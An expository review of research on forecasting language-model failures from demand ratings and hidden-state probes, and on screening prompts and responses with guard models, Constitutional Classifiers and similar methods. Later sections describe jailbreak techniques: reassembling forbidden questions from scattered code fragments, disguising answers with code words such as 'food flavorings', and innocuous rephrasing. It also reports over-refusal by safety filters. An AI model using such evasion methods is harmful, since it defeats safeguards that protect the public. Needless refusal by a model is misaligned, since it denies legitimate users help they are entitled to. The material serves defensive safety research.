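An embedding mostly reflects a question's topic and wording, which may have little to do with why a model fails on it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each question by what it requires. It uses 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is low for questions a model may have memorised, and volume. Volume matters because ten easy additions marked as a single exercise need no more mathematical skill than one addition, but give the model ten chances to make a mistake.

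In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applies the rubrics because people could not rate questions quickly enough.

Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and ran 15 language models on them. For each model, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on each question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared these classifiers with random forests that used embeddings and with a version of Llama 3.1 8B they fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

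| Test questions | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings do no better than the fine-tuned model, but they do better when the questions change, as they will for a deployed gate. On new benchmarks, the embedding-based assessor for GPT-4o scored 0.398, so reversing its predictions would have improved its score. It had probably learned which topics and phrasings went with success in its training benchmarks, and those associations didn't hold elsewhere.

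The ratings also gave more accurate probabilities. On new tasks, the average gap between predicted and observed success rates was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the fine-tuned model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, treats this as the main gain and calls the improvement in AUROC marginal. That is a fair description of the 0.022 improvement on new tasks, but the improvement on new benchmarks was 0.055.

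The forecasts were weakest for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the data, which had gaps in coverage of possible demands and too few questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature*, reports that these predictions are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 71% of the rated questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right about 71% of the time. Training the random forest takes four seconds, but a language model has to rate every new request on 18 scales before the assessor can use it. For a short question, the rating may take more computation than the answer.

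### Reading the hidden states

A probe avoids the separate rating step by using numbers that the answering model computes anyway. Most later studies start from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to produce one additional number, P(IK). P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", estimates the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. Its true value is the share of correct answers when the model answers the same question many times.

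After training on trivia, P(IK) also helped to separate questions the models could answer from those they couldn't in arithmetic, story completion and programming, though its probabilities were often inaccurate on these new tasks. Kadavath and colleagues had trained P(IK) only on questions without supporting material, but it rose when they added a relevant document to the prompt, or a useful hint to a mathematics problem. P(IK) therefore depended on more than the type of question.

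Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues showed that a much simpler method, their probe based on the difference between two averages, works on open models. They trained it on trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on other subjects without retraining. They compared it with an embedding-based assessor trained on the same trivia, and with simply asking the model how confident it was. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B:

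| Test questions | Assessor | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.759 | 0.580 | 0.826 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.583 | 0.594 | 0.708 |
| Countries of cities | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.880 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.568 | 0.665 | 0.770 |
| Simple sums | 0.449 | 0.913 | 0.835 |
| GSM8K | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.499 |

For the other five models, the assessor was slightly better than the probe on trivia, but the probe was better for all six on birth years and cities. An operator who knows exactly what users will ask may therefore do as well with an assessor, but the probe works better when the subject changes.

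The probe fails on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, where its scores for the six models ranged from 0.499 to 0.601. The same probe scored at least 0.78 for every model on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so numbers alone aren't the obstacle. The word problems take several steps, and at the end of the prompt the model hasn't written any of those steps.

The probe needs few marked answers. It worked reasonably well after training on 160 questions, and 2,560 were enough to match its performance with all 48,540. More training questions didn't help on GSM8K.

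Its scores also resemble confidence. Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for a specific answer, and those questions had the lowest scores, below those that the model answered incorrectly. Wrong answers with high scores were often near misses. Mistral 7B, for instance, dated A. A. Milne's birth to 1892 instead of 1882.

How well a probe transfers depends on the questions it was trained on, though. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained separate probes on the narrower subjects, most of the directions had almost nothing in common, which suggests that some had picked up features peculiar to one dataset. Trivia covers so many subjects that such features are less useful there, and the probe trained on it usually transferred best.

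### When the model reasons before it answers

Labelling each question from a single answer treats a model that succeeds nine times in ten the same as one that succeeds every time. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, had models answer each question K times and used the share of correct answers as the label:

ŝ(x) = (1/K) · Σ_k 1[ answer k to question x is correct ]

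K, the number of answers per prompt, was 50 for the smaller models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, a more expensive open model from OpenAI that can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort. With five answers, the label can take only six values, so it is a rough estimate.

Lugoloobi and colleagues then asked whether probes detect what is hard for the model or what is hard for people. They used about 4,000 problems from American mathematics competitions, each with a difficulty score based on how school students did on it. They trained one set of probes to predict this score and another to predict ŝ, then used a correlation to measure how well each set ranked the problems, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is an unrelated one. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success, so the hidden states predicted which problems students find hard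 more accurately than which ones the model will get wrong.

Difficulty for students and difficulty for the model are related but distinct. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty scores did, at every level of effort. The model also wrote longer reasoning for problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so a long chain of reasoning is a poor predictor of a wrong answer.

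More reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B more accurate but made its remaining errors harder to forecast. In the table, the model answers each question five times and gives its most frequent answer. The text baseline is a linear model that uses only the words of the question. The figures are averages over three sets of mathematics problems.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, non-linear probe | AUROC, text baseline |
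|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues take the non-linear probe's 0.76 as a sign that the hidden states still contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't use. That may be right, but a non-linear probe did worse than the linear one at medium effort. When they used a non-linear probe to predict ŝ on the competition problems at high effort, its correlation was 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

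Another possible explanation is that the remaining errors depend less on the prompt. The text baseline also declined, even though it doesn't use hidden states. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens does most of its computation after the probe reads its hidden states, and whether it makes a mistake may depend on a step it hasn't reached yet. Random token sampling also makes mistakes harder to predict from the prompt.

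*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a related experiment that fits this explanation. A model receives a list of an ant's moves on a grid and a proposed final position, and a probe on the model's hidden states predicts whether that position is correct. The probe scored 0.70 on short paths, which the model can partly follow without writing anything down. It scored 0.58 on paths too long for that, where the model hasn't done the calculation and the probe has no result to detect.

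This is a serious problem for forecasting, because recent models get many of their best results from long reasoning. The model also fails on fewer questions at high effort, 8% instead of 13%, so part of the decline could come from having fewer failures to learn from. The study covers only one model with adjustable effort, and its figures may not carry over to much larger models.

Forecasts of this quality can still save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to choose between five options: two small models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three levels of effort. For each question x, the router picks the option i with the highest value of

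p̂_i(x) − λ · c_i

where p̂_i(x) is the probe's estimate that option i will succeed, c_i is its average cost and λ sets how much the operator cares about cost. This gives the same choices as the earlier rule for several recipients, which minimises c_j + h_j L, with L equal to 1/λ.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70% less. On the 2025 problems of AIME, a harder competition, it matched the best option's 93.3% and cost a little over a third less. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 93.3% means 28 correct answers, and one more mistake would have lowered the score by 3.3 points. On GSM8K, the router learned to rely on a small mathematics model that was right 94.5% of the time and cost $0.34, while high effort was right 94.4% of the time and cost $2.40. An operator could have found that saving without a probe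 by comparing the models' average scores.

The router also has to run every question through each candidate model to get the hidden states. Reading a prompt takes much less compute than writing a long answer, but the compute would add up with long documents and many candidates.

### Self-knowledge or the look of a hard question

Kadavath and colleagues caution in a footnote that P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is in general, rather than whether this model knows the answer. If probes only detect questions that look hard, an operator could get the same forecasts from another model, and the probes would miss questions that look easy but that this model gets wrong.

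Superficial features can produce a high AUROC, so the score alone doesn't settle the matter. Long programming tasks tend to be harder, which is why prompt length alone scores 0.657 in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. Carlo Di Cicco, who wrote the paper, checked how much of the probe's 0.881 came from length. For each number in the hidden state, he fitted a straight line that predicted the number from the prompt's length, then subtracted the prediction. A probe trained on what was left scored 0.842, so length explains only a small part of the result. But the tasks range from easy to hard, and he didn't control for difficulty, so the probe could have reached its score by detecting hard tasks of any length.

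In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tested how well a model's correctness can be predicted from the question alone. They used a text embedder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to know many facts, to predict when Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. It scored between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. Some of its success came from the questions' subject matter, since a model that is weak in history will fail on many history questions, and some came from their format, since a model can guess the answer to a question with two options.

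They then removed these shortcuts by testing on subjects absent from training or dropping the two-option questions, and compared the embedder with a probe on Llama's hidden states.

| Dataset | Test | AUROC, text embedder | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short answers) | Original | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| | New subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA (short answers) | Original | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| | No two-option questions | 0.55 | 0.73 |
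| Explain (long answers) | Original | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| | New subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Much of the probe's original score therefore came from shortcuts. On the short-answer datasets, the embedder's score fell even more than the probe's, so the probe's lead grew. On long answers, its lead shrank by more than half. Seo and colleagues count this lead as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This overstates that awareness, because an 8-billion-parameter model also understands the question far better than a tiny embedder does. A fair test would replace the embedder with a second model about as capable as the one being probed.

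Kadavath and colleagues compared two models that were about equally capable but had learned from different text. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found no such advantage. Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were trained to predict success on exam questions without seeing the answers, and they were about equally accurate, at 77.6% and 78.2%. But always predicting success would have been at least as accurate, since Llama answers 78.3% of these questions correctly and Qwen 83.5%. If neither model learned to predict much from the questions, their similar scores are weak evidence about self-knowledge.

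The most informative test comes from *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's hidden states, and others used the hidden states of other models given the same question. The test covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. On the full test sets, probes using a model's own hidden states generally did no better than probes using another model's. Gemma 2 was an exception on factual questions, but its hidden states were usually the best for predicting the other models' successes too, so they may just represent questions better.

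Self-knowledge can be hard to detect on the full test sets, however, because the models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. On all of those, a probe that correctly detects whether Gemma knows the answer will also be right about Llama. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, where a correct prediction for one model is wrong for the other.

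On these questions, a model's own hidden states predicted its success better than other models' hidden states did in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. In a follow-up that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the advantage on two of the three factual datasets was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, and up to 0.08 at the best layer. It was close to zero in the early layers and grew towards the later ones, as one would expect if it came from the model retrieving facts from memory. In mathematics there was no advantage, and on grade-school problems other models' hidden states often predicted success better. Models of this size apparently struggle with the same features of a mathematics problem but retain different facts.

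So the hidden states contain some self-knowledge, but it is small and limited to facts. This also affects how to interpret the results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who concluded from their probe's success on new subjects that hidden states contain information about the model's own abilities that isn't in the question. Their assessor used text embeddings, and a probe on another language model's hidden states might have transferred just as well.

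Marking errors are another reason for caution. In some datasets, the answer key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong even though Bernoulli worked in both. Seo and colleagues point out that a probe can learn which subjects have incomplete answer keys and so appear to predict failure. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* describes the same danger for probes that run after the model has answered. Crude marking created a signal there that persisted on new data, so a probe's success on a new dataset doesn't rule the problem out.

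A gate that only has to decline questions most models would get wrong can use another model's hidden states about as well as those of the model answering. This helps companies that have no access to the internals of the model they use. Improving accuracy with a router is harder, because the router's choice affects the result only when one model would succeed and another would fail. Ashuach and colleagues found that every probe was much less accurate on those questions.

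## The case for screening requests for harm

People who favour screening argue that a classifier can recognise dangerous requests, such as a request for help making a nerve agent, and stop them before the model generates a response. Screening for harm requires only labelled prompts, not the record of a model's results needed to forecast its errors.

### How developers build a prompt classifier

To build a prompt classifier, a developer writes a policy, collects or generates prompts that violate it and prompts that don't, trains a model to tell the two apart, and sets a threshold. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) documents these steps for a classifier that the company Astroware AI released for anyone to download.

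Its policy covers 29 harmful areas, such as fraud and offensive hacking, and 17 areas of ordinary use, such as programming. The developers divided these into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they listed the words it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate requests a classifier is most likely to confuse with it. The entry for arson lists "accelerant" and "ignition point" as shared words, and fire investigation as a topic likely to be confused with arson.

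A language model then wrote prompts in pairs. One prompt asks for something harmful, and the other keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose. The developers gave the model real prompts to imitate, since invented prompts tend to be tidier than real ones. They also added versions disguised as role-play or in other ways, and translations that brought the total to 46 languages. Of the 1,259,451 prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to the boundary, and 17% are ordinary.

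With this data, they trained two small models, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, to write one of 75 labels, each combining a verdict with a policy area. The classifier gives prompt x the most probable label:

ℓ*(x) = argmax_ℓ p_θ( ℓ | x )

The label's probability also serves as a confidence score. For example, an operator can block requests about hacking when the score is high, and send requests for medical or legal advice to a human reviewer when the label is uncertain.

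The smaller model has an average F1 of 90.9 over seven public test sets. It flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger model has an F1 of 92.0 and flags 3.5% of harmless prompts. The developers reviewed the remaining misses and attributed most of them to wrong labels in the test sets, though they were judging their own system.

### Guard models since 2023

Researchers call classifiers that screen prompts, such as HaloGuard, or responses *guard models*. Meta released the first widely used one, Llama Guard, in 2023. It was a 7-billion-parameter language model that received a list of risk categories and a text to classify. *TRACE* (2026) reports that Llama Guard was trained on 13,997 examples. Later guard models were trained on far more data but haven't improved steadily. The table gives average F1 scores from *Prefix Probing*'s tests on five sets of prompts.

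| Guard model | Year | Parameters | Training examples | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 8 billion | not published | 78.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 2024 | 9 billion | 10,500 | 66.9 |
| WildGuard | 2024 | 7 billion | 86,759 | 85.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 billion | not published | 74.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 8 billion | 1.19 million | 85.6 |

Llama Guard 4 scores lower than its predecessor, and WildGuard matches Qwen3Guard with about a fourteenth of the data. Scores also vary widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. Qwen3Guard scores 98.6 on one set and 68.6 on another, where Llama Guard 3 scores 79.2. This is probably partly because each set has its own labelling policy, so a guard can lose points for correctly applying a different one. HaloGuard's 90.9 comes from a different collection of test sets, so it isn't comparable with the scores in the table.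 In its developers' own tests, it beat open guards with up to 27 billion parameters.

Some recent guards take the policy as input along with the prompt, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the guard. *Shieldstral* (2026) tests this ability in a 3-billion-parameter guard, which had an F1 of 91.3. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, with 20 billion parameters, scored 94.1 but generates a long chain of reasoning before each verdict, whereas Shieldstral generates a single token. The guard in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) names a risk category in its first token and explains the decision only if the operator wants it to.

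### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its first Constitutional Classifiers to stop *universal jailbreaks*, prompting methods that get detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reason that a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less dangerous, because someone without scientific training would need reliable and detailed help with many steps to make a weapon.

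The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language. For chemical weapons, the restricted topics include purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, and the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and common medications. Sharma and colleagues gave these rules to a model that had not been trained to refuse requests, and it generated prompts and responses for every topic. They then translated and paraphrased this material and rewrote some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generated new attacks. To limit false alarms, they added harmless prompts from contractors.

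They trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the prompt, and also learns to flag attempts to set up a code that would make the response unintelligible to anyone who hadn't seen the prompt. The output classifier reads only the response. After each token, it estimates whether the full response will be harmful, and the system stops the response if the estimate passes a threshold. During training, the estimate at token T is

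p_T = (1 − ω) · σ(z_T) + ω · max_{τ≤T} σ(z_τ)

where z is the classifier's raw score, σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and ω rises from 0 to 1 as training proceeds. The classifier thus starts by learning from each token's own score and ends by learning from the highest score so far. The maximum reflects how the system works in use, since one high score is enough to end the response.

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to find a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, and they could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model that doesn't refuse, and counted it as a success if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports,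 none of which answered all ten questions. When the grader required about as much detail as that model gave, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports.

But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, so it was unusable in a product. The test showed that classifiers could resist months of skilled attacks if the operator accepted a very high rate of false alarms.

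Sharma and colleagues also measured how much the input classifier contributed, using a sample of the participants' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model protected only by its training to refuse, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both the input and output classifiers. This is good evidence for screening prompts, although participants had often reworded the questions so heavily that even a model without training to refuse gave harmful answers only 16% of the time. The comparison also doesn't include the output classifier alone, which did better than the input classifier on a separate set of new jailbreaks.

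The next version used a smaller model for the classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. Sharma and colleagues also set new thresholds for the two classifiers. They tried many pairs and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms on public test sets below fixed limits, such as a rise of 0.5 percentage points on conversations with several turns. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The system refused 0.38 percentage points more of Claude.ai traffic than the unguarded model and used 23.7% more computation.

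The rise of 0.38 points is 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic described as statistically insignificant when it announced the classifiers. This figure is for a system that screens only for chemical weapons. With the broader constitution from the earlier test, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. Refusals also rose more among questions about chemistry, so the extra refusals mainly affect people who work or study in that field.

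Anthropic then opened the chemical-weapons system to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack in two respects: participants could have their answers graded immediately, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Some successful participants used codes to get past the output classifier, and the system's 2026 successor checks the prompt and response together.

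### Comparing a refusal with an agreement

A separate classifier has to read the prompt again, although the answering model has already processed it. *Prefix Probing* instead uses the probabilities that the answering model gives to different ways of starting its response. After a harmful prompt, a model trained to refuse should find a refusal relatively likely. The method gives each prompt x the score

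s(x) = mean log p( refusing opening | x ) − mean log p( agreeing opening | x )

where each mean runs over the tokens of the opening. With several openings of each kind, the method averages over those too. The table works through two invented prompts, with "I can't help" as the refusing opening and "Here is how" as the agreeing one. It gives the probability of each word in turn, treating each as one token, followed by the mean of the natural logarithms.

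| Prompt | "I can't help" | "Here is how" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9; mean −0.34 | 0.02, 0.5, 0.4; mean −1.84 | 1.50 |
| Harmless | 0.01, 0.5, 0.6; mean −1.94 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.8; mean −0.50 | −1.44 |

With a threshold of 0, the gate flags the first prompt and lets the second through. The system reuses the model's earlier processing of the prompt, so the check only has to process the few tokens of each opening, and the model doesn't have to write them. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this takes about 0.015 seconds, compared with 0.25 seconds if the model processes the prompt again.

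Hand-written openings don't always work. On Qwen3 8B, they had an AUROC of 0.299, worse than guessing, perhaps because this model usually reasons before it answers. *Prefix Probing* therefore builds openings one token at a time, keeping those whose average log-probability differs most between a few dozen harmful and harmless prompts. This raised the AUROC to 0.840.

The method's best result, with Qwen2.5 72B, is an average F1 of 86.1, slightly above the best guard models in the earlier table. It does less well on WildGuardTest, which includes many jailbreaks, scoring 81.5 against Qwen3Guard's 89.7. This is likely in part because the method rates a request by how inclined the model is to refuse it, and a jailbreak lowers that rating by making the model more likely to agree.

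### Harmfulness and refusal are separate signals

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that adding one direction to a model's hidden states makes the model refuse harmless requests. Other researchers often assumed that this direction also represents harmfulness. If so, a probe for either refusal or harmfulness would detect both.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this assumption by comparing hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. They focused mainly on the model's mistakes, where it had complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, the hidden states for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of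 the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. The hidden states thus reflected harmfulness at the first position and the coming refusal or compliance at the second.

To check that these signals affect the model's behaviour, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because "No" is also a natural way to start a refusal.

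A detector of harmfulness and a detector of refusal should therefore disagree in the two cases where the model makes a mistake. The table assumes that both detectors work perfectly.

| Request | Model's response | Harmfulness detector | Refusal detector | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | Flags | Flags | No |
| Harmful | Complies | Flags | Lets through | Yes |
| Harmless | Refuses | Lets through | Flags | No |
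| Harmless | Complies | Lets through | Lets through | No |

A gate that relies on the refusal signal misses every unsafe output, because it flags only requests that the model would have refused anyway. Relying on harmfulness instead catches those outputs, but also flags harmful requests that the model would have handled safely by itself.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on Qwen2 with harmful requests that use persuasion to get past the model's training. It classified 75% of them correctly, while Llama Guard 3 classified 17.8% correctly. The detector also kept working after they retrained the model to comply with harmful requests.

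Later work also finds that harmfulness and refusal are represented separately, but it gives less reason to rely on the harmfulness signal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which the change that accompanies refusal is almost unrelated to the harmfulness direction at every layer. Harmful and harmless prompts differ most along that direction at layer 9, by 0.95 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is only about 0.75. *HARC* (2026) also finds two separate directions but reports that jailbreaks suppress both, while Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. The *HARC* method trains the model to link the two directions, so that recognising harm leads to refusal more reliably.

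### Predicting compliance as well as harm

A response is unsafe only if the request is harmful and the model complies. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, trained a probe for each condition and multiplied the results:

p_unsafe(x) = p_harmful request(x) · p_compliance(x)

The system multiplies the chance that a request is harmful by the chance that the model will comply. If the product is above 0.5, the system replaces the last part of the network, which turns hidden states into token probabilities, with a version trained to refuse and explain why. For a request with a 95% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of compliance, the product is about 0.1, so the model responds as usual. If the chance of compliance is 80%, the product is 0.76, and the user gets a refusal in the model's own words instead of a standard message from a separate filter.

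At the end of the prompt, the combined probes have an F1 above 85 in the last few layers of Llama 3.1 8B, at least 4 points higher than a single probe trained to predict unsafe responses directly. Letting the model write a few tokens makes compliance easier to predict but makes harmfulness harder to predict. For their main tests, Han and colleagues therefore let the model write three tokens before the system decided, so those results aren't purely predictions from the prompt.

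The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. SORRY-Bench contains harmful requests, and XSTest contains harmless ones that sound dangerous. A higher XSTest score means fewer needless refusals.

| System | Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1% | 73.5 |
| Refusal component always on | 2.3% | 36.5 |
| SafeSwitch | 6.6% | 62.5 |

Switching the refusal component on only when needed avoids most of its damage, and accuracy on trivia questions hardly changes. But the XSTest score still falls by 11 points, and by as much as 23.5 points on another model. The component had also trained on requests from SORRY-Bench. When Han and colleagues trained it only on a different benchmark, the model answered 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests instead of 6.6%. The higher figure is probably closer to what an operator would see with unfamiliar requests.

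### Reading several layers at once

Most probes read one layer, and a disguised request may look harmless at that layer but harmful at another. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, designed a detector called Sentinel to use this difference. They trained a small probe on each layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt and kept the layers that separated harmful from harmless prompts well. They then disguised harmful prompts in various ways and recorded which disguises each layer's probe still detected as harmful. If two layers' probes succeeded and failed on similar disguises, they dropped one of the layers. A final classifier reads the remaining layers together, usually five to eight of them, and takes about 50 milliseconds per prompt.

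With Llama 3.1 8B, Sentinel classified an average of 93.7% of prompts correctly across four test sets, compared with 58.3% for Llama Guard 3. The comparison favors Sentinel because its training data resembles much of the test material. It was trained on 1,000 prompts with sexual content and 1,000 descriptions of ordinary scenes at home, and three of the test sets consist largely of similar material or of prompts written to get past filters for sexual content. On the fourth, which mixes tweets, harmful instructions and synthetic text, Sentinel's accuracy was 84.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B reached 82.7% when asked to judge the prompts itself. Sentinel may still be worth using because it doesn't require the model to write a verdict, but most of its advantage in accuracy disappears on more varied prompts.

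### What screening the prompt offers

Blocking a harmful request at the prompt leaves no harmful text to retract or stop midway. Even a carefully built system can fail to stop such text in time. During Anthropic's first test, a software error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the company found the error. Early screening matters even more when a model can use tools, because the model may act on a harmful request before anyone reads its response.

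Advocates also argue that screening takes little compute. This is fair for probes and *Prefix Probing*, but they need access to the answering model, and developers have to refit them for each new one. A separate guard works with any model but has to process every prompt itself. The added compute can be large. Anthropic's 2025 system had an overhead of 23.7%, including its output classifier.

A company can also change its policy without retraining the main model. Sharma and colleagues replaced their weapons constitution with one for chemistry, generated new data and trained new classifiers, leaving Claude as it was. With a guard such as Shieldstral, an operator only has to edit the written policy.

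### Requests with both good and bad uses

Many dangerous requests have legitimate versions. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the examples of a security engineer who needs to understand an exploit to fix it, a nurse asking about overdose thresholds and a historian studying chemical attacks in the First World War. Critics of screening object that it will either turn these people away or let through anyone who can imitate them.

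One reply is that classifiers can learn the difference from paired examples such as those in *HaloGuard 1.0*. Both prompts in a pair contain words such as "accelerant", so the classifier has to learn what the user wants done instead of reacting to the word. This helps when the text reveals the purpose. But if a nurse and a poisoner type the same question, a classifier that sees only the prompt has to give both the same score, however much training data it has. People with bad intentions can also copy the legitimate wording. In Anthropic's red-team test, rephrasing a harmful question as an innocuous one was among the most successful strategies.

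When different people send the same prompt, whether to block it depends on who usually sends it and how much damage an answer could do. Chow's rule applies, with p as the share of senders who would misuse the answer. If one sender in a thousand would, blocking is worthwhile only when helping that person is more than a thousand times as bad as refusing a request. That is plausible for detailed instructions on producing a nerve agent, but much less so for overdose thresholds, which nurses need for their work.

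This reasoning supports strict screening for a few subjects and lenient screening for the rest. *HaloGuard 1.0* takes a similar approach, with a policy that allows few exceptions for chemical and biological weapons but many for drugs and fraud. It also warns that false alarms are especially likely for self-harm, where the person asking may be looking for support. An operator can also ask for evidence that isn't in the prompt, as Anthropic does when it verifies security professionals, but this doesn't help a nurse or historian who has no verified account.

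## The case for judging the response instead of the prompt

A harmful request does no damage if the model declines it. People who favour judging responses therefore want a gate to check at least part of the response before blocking anything. Mishra and colleagues hold this view and measured how often harmful prompts lead to harmless responses.

A gate that has both the prompt and the response can always ignore the response, so the best such gate can't do worse than the best gate that has only the prompt. It can do much better when the outcome varies between attempts. Suppose a model responds unsafely to a prompt in three of ten attempts. A gate that has only the prompt has to treat all ten alike. With the earlier penalties of 100 for a bad output and 2 for withholding any output, answering all ten gives a total penalty of 300, and refusing all ten gives 20. A gate that checks the responses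 and withholds only the three unsafe ones reduces the total to 6.

Judging the response also helps when a nurse and a poisoner type the same question. Neither the prompt nor the response shows who is asking, but the response shows how much help the model is about to give. A gate can let through a general explanation of overdose and block detailed instructions for causing one.

### Why Anthropic stopped judging prompts and responses separately

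Anthropic's 2025 classifiers checked the prompt and the response separately. In further tests of that design, Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that exploited the separation. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker hides a forbidden question in harmless-looking pieces, such as the text returned by functions scattered through a computer program, and tells the model to join the pieces and answer. The input classifier receives only what looks like ordinary code. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its response, such as by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The output classifier can't decode the response because it doesn't have the prompt, which explains the disguise.

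Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Under two attacks that combined hidden questions with disguised responses, it scored 49% and 32.3%. Cunningham and colleagues found this difference between the attacks worrying, because attackers may be able to find others that reduce the model's abilities even less.

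The exchange classifier makes both kinds of attack harder because it reads the response together with the conversation. A scattered question often becomes recognisable once the model starts reassembling it, and "food flavorings" looks suspicious next to the instruction that introduced the term. Cunningham and colleagues ran an input classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, on the whole exchange, without needing a special training method.

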